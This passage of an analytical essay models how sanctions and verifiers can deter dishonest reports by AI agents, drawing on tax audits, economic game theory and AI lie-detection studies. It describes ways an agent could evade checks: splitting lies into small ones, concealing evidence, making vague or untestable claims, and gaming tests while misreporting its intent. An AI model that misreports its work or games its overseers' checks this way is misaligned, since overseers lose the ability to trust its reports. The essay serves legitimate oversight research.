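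Raising a proportional penalty does not solve the problem. If a liar splits a total distortion T into n equal parts, the expected payoff is T(1 − (1 + θ)T/n). He can therefore undo a tenfold increase in 1 + θ by telling ten times as many lies, each a tenth of the size. With θ = 9, ten lies of 0.05 earn an expected total of 0.25, the same as one lie of 0.5 with no sanction. A flat sanction of 1 for each catch works better, because splitting reduces the expected loss but never produces an expected profit. On average, one lie of 0.5 loses 0.25, and fifty lies of 0.01 lose 0.005 in total.

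Splitting a large lie into smaller ones can reduce the harm to the audience. If a lie of size x does harm of x² on its own, two lies of 0.25 do half as much harm as one lie of 0.5. But if a reader adds the statements up, as with the items in a budget, the harm depends on the total, so splitting does not reduce it.

Supporters of relying on the detection curve can reply that the verifier should check the total distortion as well as each statement. Suppose this check catches a total distortion of 0.5 half the time and cancels all the gains when it does. If it is independent of the checks on single statements, two lies of 0.25 earn 0.1875, and splitting them further cannot earn more than 0.25. The tax model already includes such a check, because the chance of detection depends on total reported income. Kleven and colleagues also assume that an audit uncovers either everything or nothing, so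 spreading the hidden income over several boxes on the form does not lower the risk.

Auditors of company accounts face the same problem. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) rejects the idea that a misstatement is immaterial just because it falls below a numerical threshold. According to the Journal of Accountancy (1999), companies and auditors must evaluate misstatements both individually and together. FindLaw's *Securities Litigation Alert* adds that they must also consider misstatements from earlier reporting periods, and that one misstatement cannot make up for another. Under the guidance, an intentional misstatement may be illegal even if the item is immaterial, which makes it stricter on small falsehoods than Mookherjee and Png, who would permit some very minor acts.

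Pooling test results across reports can also expose lies that are too small to catch one at a time. If an agent reports 90% instead of a true 88% in 150 reports, the ten-test verifier runs 1,500 tests in total. With the results pooled, it can catch the overstatement about 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. Waiting for a single flag would not work, because the verifier would flag at least one of the 150 reports 97% of the time for this agent and about 86% of the time for an honest one.

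Pooling also lowers the sanction needed for deterrence. The 150 false reports gain 1,500 units in total. If the developer can withdraw that entire gain when the pooled check fails, a sanction of 375 units for the whole batch, or 2.5 per report, removes the profit. When the verifier checks reports separately, the sanction must be about 407 units for each caught report.

These methods work only when the statements measure the same thing. A verifier can pool a hundred pass rates, but it has no obvious way to add a two-point overstatement of a pass rate to an exaggeration of how carefully the agent reviewed the code. So an agent can still avoid a check on the total by spreading small lies over unrelated claims.

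## The case for changing the checks instead of the penalties

The sanctions in the two answers so far are based on a fixed detection curve. But a liar can often lower the curve, for example by deleting a log, wording a claim so that nobody can test it, or telling a kind of lie that the verifier seldom examines. Such efforts to avoid being caught are called avoidance. A heavier sanction makes avoidance more worthwhile, so each increase leads partly to more concealment instead of more honesty. Better checks may therefore achieve more than larger penalties. Economic research on avoidance concerns people and firms, so applying its results to AI systems is an inference.

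### How heavier penalties encourage concealment

If a liar gains b from an undetected lie and loses s if caught, lowering the chance of detection by one percentage point raises the liar's expected gain by (b + s)/100. When b is 10, that increase is 0.2 for a penalty of 10 and 1 for a penalty of 90.

Suppose the verifier catches a lie half the time if the liar makes no effort to hide it, and that e units of effort reduce the probability to 0.5/(1 + e). If liars couldn't hide their lies, a sanction of 10 would remove the profit. But a liar who can does best to spend 2.2 units on hiding at that sanction, which lowers the chance of detection to 16% and leaves him 4.7 units ahead. At a sanction of 40, he spends 4 units, the chance of detection falls to 10%, and he still gains 1 unit. Honesty becomes the better choice only when the sanction exceeds 50.5, about five times what would be enough if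 liars couldn't hide their lies.

Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, treats the effort spent on avoiding detection as a pure loss to society. Some firms, for example, employ staff to enforce their document destruction policies, and the chip maker Rambus allegedly held an annual "shred day". Other firms avoid writing things down, and so lack records that would help them run the business. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, shows that because offenders use resources to avoid detection, the best fine is not necessarily the highest possible one.

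Legislators could also punish the cover-up, as the United States did after the Enron scandal when it raised sentences for obstruction of justice. Sanchirico thinks this works poorly, because a penalty for hiding evidence also gives offenders a reason to conceal that they hid it. He prefers to design investigations that make concealment harder by exploiting the limits of people's memory and reasoning and how easily agreements to lie together break down.

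In the example above, a higher sanction always lowers the liar's payoff, so avoidance weakens the penalty's effect without reversing it, but in other cases the effect can reverse. *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* (Langlais, 2006) finds that people may commit more crimes once avoidance is possible, and *Crime and punishment: When tougher antitrust enforcement leads to higher overcharge* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013) finds that they may commit more serious ones.

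In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a group of offenders decides in each period how serious an offence to commit and how much to spend on hiding it. Any member can inform the police in return for a lower penalty, so the group holds together only if each member expects to gain more by staying than by informing. A higher fine for every offence makes staying less attractive, and the group spends more on concealment to compensate. This makes detection less likely, so a more serious offence is more likely to be profitable, and the group commits one. If the fine instead rises more steeply with seriousness while its level stays the same, the group commits a milder offence.

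A single liar can respond in the same way. Suppose that a lie of x points gains x units if it goes undetected and draws a sanction of x²/40 if it is caught. The verifier catches any lie half the time, or a quarter of the time if the liar spends 18 units on concealment. His best unconcealed lie is 20 points and earns 5 units on average, while his best concealed lie is 60 points and earns 4.5, so he tells the smaller one. Adding 4 units to every sanction reduces these payoffs to 3 and 3.5, and he switches to the concealed lie of 60 points. Doubling every sanction instead makes concealed lies unprofitable and reduces his best unconcealed lie to 10 points. Adding more than 18 units to every sanction would also work, because it makes both kinds of lie unprofitable.

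The perverse result depends on the setting. In Jensen and colleagues' model of price-fixing firms, a higher fine raises the overcharge only if the firms can apply for leniency. Without leniency, a higher fine always lowers the overcharge, because a high cartel price gives members more reason to undercut one another. The perverse result is also less likely if offenders keep their gains after detection, but a training program normally withholds them.

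Heavier penalties can also lead a verifier to monitor less strictly. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) studies an inspector whose employer sees only how many offenders he catches. Very strict monitoring deters most people and leaves few to catch, so he can often catch the same number with less effort by monitoring loosely. If gains from the offence are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the number of detections peaks when he catches 62.5% of offenders with a fine of 8, and 50% with a fine of 10. No reward for detections can make him monitor more strictly than that, so at least half the population offends in both cases. With other distributions of gains, a heavier fine can increase the number of offences. A developer who rewarded an AI verifier for each lie it flagged might run into the same problem.

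### When better detection leads to more lying

Losing the audience's trust can deter a liar even without a sanction. Two models of communication without sanctions give opposite results for the effect of better detection.

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025), the sender commits in advance to how often she will lie in each situation, and the receiver knows these rates. The paper's example is a politician who always wants war, but the model also fits an agent that always wants its program released. Suppose a third of the agent's programs are ready, and the company releases a program if it is at least 50% likely to be ready. The verifier flags some false reports but no true ones.

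Without detection, the agent does best by reporting "ready" for every ready program and for half of the unready ones. A "ready" report is then true half the time, which is just enough for the company to release the program. If the verifier catches a quarter of all lies, an unflagged "ready" report is more credible, so the agent can lie about up to two thirds of the unready programs before the company stops believing it.

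| Chance that the verifier flags a lie | Unready programs reported as ready | Programs released |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 25% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 75% | 93% | 53% |

Up to a detection rate of 50%, the extra lies cancel the benefit of better detection, and the company does no better than with no verifier. Above 50%, the company gains, but the agent also starts to lie about ready programs. At 75%, it reports 53% of them as "not ready". If the verifier flags such a report, the program must be ready. If it doesn't, the program is still likely enough to be ready that the company releases it.

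Vague statements make detection useless in this model. If the agent is allowed to say that the program is "either ready or not ready", the verifier can never flag that statement, and the agent can get the same releases as it could without a verifier. Min and Ederer also find that detection makes no difference to either side when there are three or more possible states instead of two.

*Lies and Consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) reaches a more hopeful result when the sender makes no commitment and partly shares the receiver's interests. The sender knows a number t between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to take an action equal to t, but the sender prefers a slightly higher one, t + b. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they prefer. The receiver detects a lie with a known probability and can then respond with an action the sender dislikes.

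Let b be 0.1, so that an honest sender has a loss of 0.01. Suppose that when the receiver catches a lie, it chooses whichever end of the scale is further from the claim. A sender who knows that t is 0.425 would like an action of 0.525, and might claim 0.5. If the lie goes undetected, the loss is only 0.0006. If it is caught, the receiver chooses 1 and the loss is 0.226. With a 5% chance of detection, the average loss is 0.0119, so honesty is better. No other lie is more tempting, so truth-telling by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. With a 4% chance of detection, the most tempting lie has an average loss of 0.0096, which is less than the loss from honesty, so truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium.

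Near-certain detection can also prevent full honesty, because some senders want the action the receiver takes after catching a lie and can lie in order to be caught. Balbuzanov finds that if messages must be precise, full honesty is possible only for a middle range of detection rates and for certain detection. If the sender may be vague, full honesty is possible at every sufficiently high detection rate. Vagueness therefore helps the receiver in his model, whereas in Min and Ederer's it makes detection useless.

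The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about whether the sender can commit and how much the sender's and receiver's interests overlap. Min and Ederer contrast their result with a model by Dziuda and Salas, where the sender also wants the same action whatever the truth but cannot commit, and detection reduces lying. Full honesty is never an equilibrium in either of these models, because the sender and receiver have no shared interests, and in Balbuzanov's model it is impossible once b exceeds 0.25. Balbuzanov's result also shows only that an honest equilibrium can exist, not that senders and receivers will reach it.

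An AI model with fixed weights lies at fairly stable rates that its developer can measure, which resembles commitment. But training can add a penalty for being caught, whereas in Min and Ederer's model being caught carries no penalty in itself. In the example with 50% detection, an agent that always reports "ready" has a third of its reports flagged. If a release is worth 10 units to the agent, this strategy earns it 6.7 units on average, compared with 3.3 for honesty. A penalty above 10 units per flag would make honesty the better strategy. A better verifier may therefore accomplish little unless the liar is also penalized when caught.

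### Random checks that catch lies of any size

People respond to a check on a superficial feature mainly by removing that feature. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models writers who face a penalty if a detector decides that a language model wrote their text. They can edit out whatever the detector looks for, such as the word "delve". Some then use the language model more than they would have without a detector, because the editing also removes some of the weaknesses in its output. In abstracts of research papers, many words became more common after language models became available, then less common. The paper is about people who hide their use of a tool, not AI systems that lie, but the same could happen with a verifier that judges whether a report sounds honest.

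A thorough check tests the claim itself. Suppose again that a quick check catches a lie of size x with probability x² and that the lie gains x, so that the sanction needed grows without limit as lies get smaller. Now let the developer pick 20% of reports at random for a thorough check that catches any lie. The detection curve becomes

p(x) = 0.2 + 0.8x².

The smallest sufficient sanction is still the gain multiplied by the escapes per catch:

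s(x) = x × 0.8(1 − x²) / (0.2 + 0.8x²).

The sanction needed to deter a lie is 0.04 for a lie of 0.01 and 0.38 for a lie of 0.1. It peaks at just under 0.83 for a lie of about 0.36, then falls to 0.75 for a lie of 0.5 and 0.16 for a lie of 0.9. A flat sanction of 0.83 therefore deters lies of every size. Random checks succeed where the quick check fails because, as lies get smaller, the gain still falls to zero but the chance of detection no longer does.

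The sanction of 0.83 assumes that the quick check keeps working. If a liar learns to evade it completely, only the thorough check remains, and the largest lie earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.63 on average. A sanction of 4 deters every lie even then. If a quick check reruns 10 tests and a thorough one reruns 10,000, the developer faces the following choice:

| Reports checked thoroughly | Average tests per report | Flat sanction needed | Flat sanction needed if liars evade the quick check |
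|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | No finite sanction is enough | No finite sanction is enough |
| 1% | 110 | 4.93 | 99 |
| 5% | 510 | 2.08 | 19 |
| 20% | 2,008 | 0.83 | 4 |

Thorough checks on 20% of reports take about 200 times the resources of quick checks alone. Checking only 1% takes far fewer resources, but preventing evasion then requires a sanction of 99 that falls on one lie in a hundred. This brings back the problem with rare, heavy penalties, which are hard to use because they make the training signal noisy. If sanctions are capped at 2, quick checks alone leave small lies profitable, so a developer would need to check about 5.4% of reports thoroughly.

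Random checks also help with the pass mark, where a small lie gains as much as a large one. If a random 20% of reports get a full rerun in addition to the ten-test check, the chance of catching the agent that reports 90% instead of 88% rises from 2.4% to 22%, and the required sanction falls from about 407 units to about 36.

The agent must not be able to predict which reports will get a thorough check, or it could be honest only in those cases. The developer should therefore choose which reports to check after the agent has submitted them, and the checks should give no advance sign that the agent can recognise. The thorough check must also be accurate. If some tests fail at random, a full rerun may contradict an honest report, and the agent will sometimes be penalised for telling the truth.

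For many claims no such check exists. Rerunning a test suite can confirm a reported pass rate, but not how carefully an agent reviewed the code, whether it expected a plan to work, or why it chose one method over another. A forecast may take years to check, and a verifier may not understand a research result well enough to test it. Checking such claims more thoroughly can raise the detection curve, but the chance of catching a very small lie may still be close to zero. A developer could borrow Sanchirico's approach and make concealment harder, for example by asking an agent detailed questions that are hard to answer consistently with invented details.

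### Rewarding a separate admission

A developer can also try to get the liar to report the lie. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the usual model of enforcement. Suppose an offender faces a 20% chance of a sanction of 10, an expected loss of 2. If the authority offers a guaranteed sanction of 1.9 to offenders who report themselves, he does slightly better by reporting, and deterrence is almost unchanged. The authority no longer has to detect him, and he bears no risk of the full sanction. He also has less reason to hide evidence, a benefit that, as Sanchirico notes, most work on self-reporting overlooks.

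The scheme works less well if the chance of detection, p, depends on the size of the lie, x. With p = x² and a sanction of 2, a lie of 0.1 has an expected sanction of only 0.02. If admitting the lie also means giving up the gain, staying silent is worth 0.079 units on average. The developer would have to offer a larger reward than that for admitting the lie, but then lying and admitting it would earn more than honesty.

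Feess and Walzl's *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* models offenders who learn more about their own chance of being caught after the offence, then decide whether to report themselves. Those who learn they are unlikely to be caught have less reason to report. An AI agent that knows how small its lie was and how the verifier works could be in a similar position.

Separating the reward for admitting a lie from the reward for the original answer avoids rewarding agents for lying. After reporting its result, the agent answers a question about whether the report was accurate. The training program rewards a truthful answer, whether it admits a lie or correctly denies one. Honest agents can earn this reward too, and dishonest agents lose nothing by admitting a lie.

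Suppose a truthful reply earns 1 unit, and a false denial earns 1 unit if it escapes detection and nothing otherwise. The ten-test verifier catches the overstatement of 88% as 90% 2.4% of the time, so admitting the lie earns 1 unit and denying it earns 0.976 on average. This small difference favours the truth, though training may take a long time to pick it up. If the agent also lost the 10 units it had earned for the release when it admitted the lie, denial would be far more profitable. Telling the truth also has an advantage only if the verifier rejects false denials more often than true admissions.

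OpenAI published a training method of this kind in December 2025. A version of its GPT-5 Thinking model gave an answer and then, on request, wrote a "confession" about whether it had followed its instructions. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, and this reward did not affect the reward for the answer. OpenAI reported that the model often admitted to lies and omissions in its answers, and that training made the confessions modestly more honest.

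This method reveals lies but leaves the reward for them unchanged. If the developer used admissions to reduce that reward, the model would again have a reason to deny lying. After training, a company could still use admissions to decide which reports to check, and save its thorough checks for reports without one. But a model can admit only what it recognises as false, and it may not recognise a rounded figure or a slightly generous summary as a lie.

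## Whether large falsehoods are in fact easier to catch

Penalizing small lies more heavily and relying on the higher risk of detection for large ones both assume that larger lies are more likely to be caught. We might expect this because a larger gap between a claim and the truth stands out more from random noise, may contradict more other facts, and may attract more checking. Each of these reasons holds only under certain conditions.

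Noise matters when the verifier works from a sample, so the ten-test verifier catches overstatements of 70 points but rarely those of 2. But a program that compares the report with the log of the full run has no sampling noise, so it catches an overstatement of a tenth of a point as reliably as one of 70 points.

A false statement can also conflict with other records. If a verifier has an independent 20% chance of checking each record, it catches a lie that conflicts with one record 20% of the time and a lie that conflicts with five records 67% of the time. An invented meeting may conflict with a calendar, an expense claim and the memories of the people supposedly present, whereas an invented remark at a real meeting conflicts with much less. But a larger lie does not necessarily conflict with more records. For example, changing 88% to 99% conflicts with the same log as changing it to 90%.

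Verifiers with limited time tend to examine surprising claims, but they cannot see how far a claim is from the truth. They may check an agent's accurate report of a 100% pass rate, yet overlook a report of 90% when the true rate is 20%, because 90% looks ordinary.

### What taxpayers expect

Klepper and Nagin (1989), in *Tax Compliance and Perceptions of the Risks of Detection and Criminal Prosecution*, asked 163 students in an evening master's programme to judge the risks facing a fictional plumber who hid income from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The students had considerable experience of filing tax returns, since their average age was 35 and nearly all were or had been middle managers. The plumber earned $35,000 in wages, which his employer reported to the IRS, and either $5,000 or $15,000 from side jobs. The students estimated the chance that the IRS would find at least half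 of what he hid if he concealed 25%, 50% or 90% of his side income.

Their estimates of the chance of detection rose with the amount hidden. In a regression on the 489 answers, each additional $1,000 hidden added about 3.9 percentage points to the estimate when the side income was $5,000, and about 1.8 points when it was $15,000. Hiding 90% instead of 25% therefore added roughly 13 points for the smaller income and 17 for the larger. These increases are much smaller than the 65 points expected if the chance of detection equaled the share hidden (p = x).

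Both the dollar amount and the percentage mattered. An extra $1,000 had 2.2 times as large an effect at an income of $5,000 as at $15,000. The effect would have been the same at both incomes if the students had considered only dollars, and three times as large at the smaller income if they had considered only percentages. The result differed significantly from both predictions.

Klepper and Nagin had expected this pattern because of how the IRS works. The agency chooses what to audit partly by how much tax it could recover, which depends on the dollar amount unreported. To prove that someone hid cash income, auditors often have to compare the person's spending and savings with their reported income, and the evidence is clearer when a larger share of income is missing.

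Percentages can matter to an AI verifier for a similar reason. Suppose one agent reports a failure rate of 10% when it is 12%, and another reports 1% when it is 3%. Both are off by 2 points, so a verifier that reruns 150 tests will find about three more failures than either claim implies. Those three extra failures are 0.8 standard deviations above the 15 implied by the first claim, but 2.5 above the 1.5 implied by the second, so the second lie is much easier to catch.

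The students also thought the IRS was more likely to catch the plumber overstating his gifts to charity than hiding the same amount of side income. A taxpayer has to produce evidence for a deduction, whereas the IRS has to find evidence of unreported cash on its own. For deductions, the amount and the percentage both had the predicted effects only after Klepper and Nagin allowed for the possibility that even a true deduction of $5,000 would look suspicious. The income questions always came first, which may have affected the comparison.

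These answers show how likely the students thought detection was, not how often it actually happens. Each student judged all three amounts side by side, which may have encouraged estimates that rose with the amount. Perceptions still matter for deterrence, and students who thought detection was more likely were less willing to take the plumber's risk themselves.

### Independent records in the Danish audits

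Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax agency to draw a random sample of about 42,800 taxpayers and select some of them for thorough, unannounced audits of the returns they filed in 2007. The auditors found that taxpayers had evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties such as employers and banks also reported, and on 37% of the income that only the taxpayers reported. Since third parties reported 95% of all income, overall evasion was only about 1.8%.

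The figures measure how much people evaded, not how often the agency caught them, but detection is the most likely explanation. In Kleven and colleagues' model, the chance of detection rises steeply once a person hides wages as well as cash, because employers report wages to the agency. These reports let the agency find a small discrepancy in wages as easily as a large one. The amount hidden matters because it determines whether the lie conflicts with an independent record.

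The second stage of the experiment supports this reading. The agency sent some taxpayers a letter saying it would certainly audit them, told others they had a 50% chance of an audit, and sent a third group no letter. The letters made people more likely to raise the income they reported themselves, and the certain audit had the stronger effect. Taxpayers audited the year before also reported more income, almost all of it income that no third party reported. The threat of more checking had little effect where records already existed, because there was little misreporting left to correct.

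Audits count only the evasion they detect, so Kleven and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. Cash leaves few traces, and the true evasion rate for self-reported income may be well above 37%, which would widen the contrast with recorded income. A developer who studied only the lies a verifier flagged would have the same problem, because the data would omit the lies it missed, which might include large ones. Measuring a detection curve therefore requires statements whose truth someone knows independently of the verifier.

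### What AI verifiers catch

Tax inspectors and AI verifiers work differently, so applying the tax results to AI is an inference. Direct tests of AI verifiers exist, but most use errors or hallucinations, which a model can produce without intending to deceive anyone.

In some of these tests, larger errors are easier to catch. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, inserted wrong numbers of three sizes into answers about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. They fed the answers to Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, and used statistics of its internal states to separate wrong answers from right ones. The results below are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right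 one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Each figure is for the best statistic.

| Questions | Smallest errors | Middle errors | Largest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Historical years | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Counting words | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| All three mixed | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Larger errors are easier to detect in every row, but the subject matters more than the size, and the smallest multiplication errors are easier to detect than the largest errors about history. The detection method matters even more. When Yeats and colleagues compared each answer's score with the scores of the same answer shifted by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction, the AUROC for the smallest errors on mixed questions rose to 0.96. The study used one model, which had not produced the wrong answers itself. An AUROC averages over all false alarm rates,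 so it does not give the probability p(x) that a working verifier would catch an error of a given size.

Results for written answers partly agree. In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated false answers to 10,000 medical questions and found that those that were harder to detect were closer in meaning to the correct answers. On the hardest third or so, the best model's F1 score was as low as 0.625. F1 combines the share of false answers that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A detector that flagged every answer would score 0.67 on a set where half the answers are false.

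However, Pandit and colleagues defined a false answer's difficulty by how many of three language models it had fooled, so the low scores on hard answers partly follow from that definition. The link between difficulty and closeness in meaning is more informative, because they measured closeness separately.

*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports a starker contrast for detectors that compare an answer's meaning with that of its source. When the false answers were taken from other questions, and so had little to do with the source, the false alarm rate was 0%. On one set of plausible answers with subtle factual errors, it was 100%, so the method was useless there.

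*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) found that larger falsehoods were often harder to catch. A language model wrote nine types of false answer to questions about company filings, and a separate step confirmed which answers were false. Another language model was then tested as the detector on 4,086 examples. In seven of the nine types, the false answers it missed differed more from the correct answer or the source than the ones it caught. The detector missed 5.3% of false answers about regulation, 6.8% of those with wrong numbers, and 46.8% of a type that mostly consisted of long insertions.

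This result contradicts the premise only if a larger rewrite is a larger falsehood. Chen and colleagues measured distance mostly by how many words changed or overlapped. Turning $5 million into $500 million changes one word and makes the figure a hundred times too large, while a long, vague addition changes many words and may contain only one doubtful claim. The long additions may also have given the detector nothing specific to look up in the filing. Much of the difference between types of error came from the detector's prompt. When Chen and colleagues rewrote it so that the detector first decided whether an answer was false and only then named the type of error, accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on reasoning errors and from 93% to 99% on wrong numbers.

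Company accounts allow a cleaner measure of size. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) changed one figure at a time in the accounts of 43 large American companies, mostly by 0.5% to 20%. A simple program then checked 15 relationships that had to hold, such as net income being the same in two statements. With almost no tolerance for discrepancies, it caught 53% of the errors and raised no false alarms. It caught small errors about as often as large ones. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 14% of inconsistencies between years, because it checked few of the relationships between years.

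Size began to matter when the program ignored small discrepancies, because smaller errors then escaped. It caught 39% of the errors with a tolerance of 1%, 22% with 5%, and 4% with 20%. In this case, larger errors are easier to catch because a developer chose a tolerance, and removing it would make size irrelevant again. That is possible only where honest figures agree exactly. When Panda extended the program to 30 relationships, some of which did not hold exactly in the simplified accounts, it caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts.

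Language models often made the same mistake. Panda gave fourteen of them a checklist and 62 altered and 43 unaltered sets of accounts. Their false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every set. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 41 of the unaltered sets. In 39 of those cases its arithmetic was correct, but it mistook lines missing from the simplified accounts for errors. This shows that a verifier looking for contradictions can also find them in honest statements.

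Qwen 3 235B caught all the errors below 1% and 93% of those above 20%, but these rates mean little because it also flagged 74% of the unaltered accounts. Each size group also contained only 15 or 16 errors. Claude Sonnet 4 caught every error without a false alarm, but some of the altered figures were easy to spot because they had decimals in tables of whole millions. After Panda rounded them, the model caught 79%.

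### Detectors of deliberate lies

The closest evidence on deliberate lies of different sizes is about human lies. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) had 1,042 participants write a true account of an event in their lives and then a deceptive version with false details mixed in. For example, a participant might exaggerate the damage from a car accident to get more money. The participants then marked their own lies, which made up about a third of the words on average.

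The best detector, a language model that Loconte and Kleinberg trained on these accounts, caught 73% of the deceptive versions but also flagged 45% of the true ones. Lies made up 34% of the words in the deceptive accounts it caught and 29% in those it missed, a small but statistically significant difference. Loconte and Kleinberg also tested a detector from earlier research that had classified 79% of statements correctly in other collections. It classified 56% of these accounts correctly, catching 35% of the deceptive versions and flagging 24% of the true ones. The smaller amount of falsehood may explain part of that drop, but so may the new subject matter.

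Tests on lying AI systems have varied factors other than the size of the lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four lie detectors on 31 models instructed to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. On models trained to lie, three of the detectors did much worse. The fourth, a language model that reads the suspect's written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which is the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it let pass. Cooney and colleagues caution that their method of confirming what the models believed favoured this detector. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, can recognise types of lie absent from its training, such as a model's false claim not to know an answer.

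None of these studies varied the size of a deliberate lie by an AI system. Their results for inserted errors may not apply to lies, because the two can leave different traces. If a probe responds to whether a model represents its own statement as false, it might flag a two-point overstatement as readily as a seventy-point one. But it might respond more weakly to a rounded figure that the model barely represents as false, and the published results don't show which happens.

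### Easy to check or hard to check

Whether a false claim is caught often depends more on the type of claim than on how far it is from the truth. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two language models as reviewers on 145 errors in research manuscripts. The better one, Pixtral-Large, found about 70% of invalid statistical claims but only 20% to 36% of contradictions between numbers. The other, Qwen2.5-VL, found 17% to 28% of the invalid claims and almost none of the contradictions. Prompting the models to verify the manuscript raised the overall detection rate from 12% to 22%.

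Language models that grade other models' work may miss lies that are partly true. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds that judges sometimes accept fragmentary evidence as proof that a system has fully met a requirement. An agent that did part of a task and claimed to have done all of it could therefore pass. But when three leading models graded programming tasks, their sets of errors overlapped by only 21%, so one judge may catch a false claim that another accepts.

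Some falsehoods are easier for people to check than others, and researchers can measure this directly. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) gives five people 15 seconds to find a false word in a model's output. It classes a hallucination as obvious if at least four succeed and as elusive if no more than two do, with response times deciding some cases in between. The measure does not include how far the word is from the truth.

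A program that compares an agent's report with the test log will catch even a tiny numerical falsehood, such as a claim that 4,112 tests passed when the log shows 4,111. A much more serious falsehood may be impossible to check. For example, an agent might write code designed only to satisfy the tests, then say that it was trying to solve the underlying problem. The test log doesn't show what the agent intended. Even in experiments, researchers struggle to establish what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues found that many models trained to lie could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. There is also no obvious way to measure how far a false statement about intentions is from the truth.

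Detection can appear to depend on a lie's size when it actually depends on whether the lie can be checked. Suppose that 80% of large lies and 20% of small ones conflict with a record, and that a verifier catches 90% of the lies that conflict with a record and 5% of the rest. It will then catch 73% of large lies and 22% of small ones, only because large lies conflict with a record more often. An agent that learned to tell large lies only where no record existed would face a 5% chance of detection instead of the 73% average. A flat sanction that seemed high enough for large lies could then be far too low.

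### A detection curve at a fixed false alarm rate

To settle whether larger lies are easier to catch, a developer would need false statements of known size and honest statements that match them in subject and wording. She could set a verifier to flag a fixed share of the honest statements, for example 5%, then count how many false ones it flags at each distance from the truth. She would have to plot the results separately for claims that conflict with an available record and claims that do not. The false statements should include lies that a model chose to tell while knowing the truth, since planted errors might be easier or harder to detect.

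*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compares types of flaw instead of sizes. Language models looked for omissions, contradictions and invented facts in chains of reasoning, and omissions were the hardest to find. With a general prompt, the models caught 31% of omissions. With a prompt that listed the possible flaws, they caught 79% at the same false alarm rate of 20%, so they had become better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. A prompt aimed at omissions raised the figure to 90%, but the false alarm rate rose to 50%, so part of that gain may only mean that the models flagged more readily.

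The smallest lies require the most data to test whether a verifier flags them more often than honest reports. If it flags 5% of honest reports and 30% of lies of a certain size, about 35 reports of each kind are enough for an 80% chance of showing the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it flags 6% of the lies, the same test requires about 8,100 of each.

Such small differences matter because false alarms also affect the sanction that deterrence requires. The earlier formula assumed that honest reports never draw a penalty. If the verifier flags them with probability f, honesty earns −f s(x) on average, and a lie is no better than honesty when

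s(x) ≥ b(x) (1 − p(x)) / (p(x) − f).

The sanction needed to deter a lie now depends on how much more often the verifier flags lies than honest reports. If a lie gains 0.1 and the verifier flags it 6% of the time, a sanction of about 1.6 would be enough with no false alarms, but a 5% false alarm rate raises that to 9.4. If the verifier flags the lie no more often than the truth, no sanction is enough.

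## Whether liars switch to smaller or deniable lies

A liar who can no longer tell large lies safely may become honest, tell smaller lies, or switch to claims that nobody can prove false. A sanction high enough to make every lie unprofitable should produce honesty. If the sanction is the same for every lie but larger lies are more likely to be caught, liars should tell smaller ones. If liars adapt to whatever a verifier misses, they should switch to claims it cannot test, however far those claims are from the truth. Experiments with people have found all three responses.

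### An investment game with deniable lies

In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2019) designed a game that exposes some lies but not others. A project manager receives three cards, each with a 50% chance of showing a star, and reports his number of stars to an investor. The investor then decides whether to invest 100 tokens. A computer draws one of the three cards at random and shows it to both players. An investor who invested ends up with 300 tokens if the card has a star and 30 if it is blank. The manager earns 230 tokens if the investor invests and 30 if not, whatever the card shows.

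A drawn card can disprove only a claim of three stars, because both a star and a blank are consistent with a claim of one or two. If a manager claims three, the chance of exposure rises steadily with the size of the lie, by about 33 percentage points for each missing star. A manager who claims one or two cannot be exposed, even if he has none.

Participants at a laboratory in Lyon played 27 rounds. Some managers met a randomly chosen investor each round, while others kept the same investor throughout and so had a reputation to protect. The percentages below show how often managers who lied at least once told each lie when they had the opportunity.

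| Lie | Chance of exposure | Changing partners | Same partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims three stars, has none | 100% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Claims three stars, has one | 67% | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Claims three stars, has two | 33% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Claims two stars with fewer, or one with none | 0% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

Reputation nearly eliminated the lies most likely to be exposed but left deniable lies almost as common as before. Overall, untrue announcements fell from 50.4% to 30.5%.

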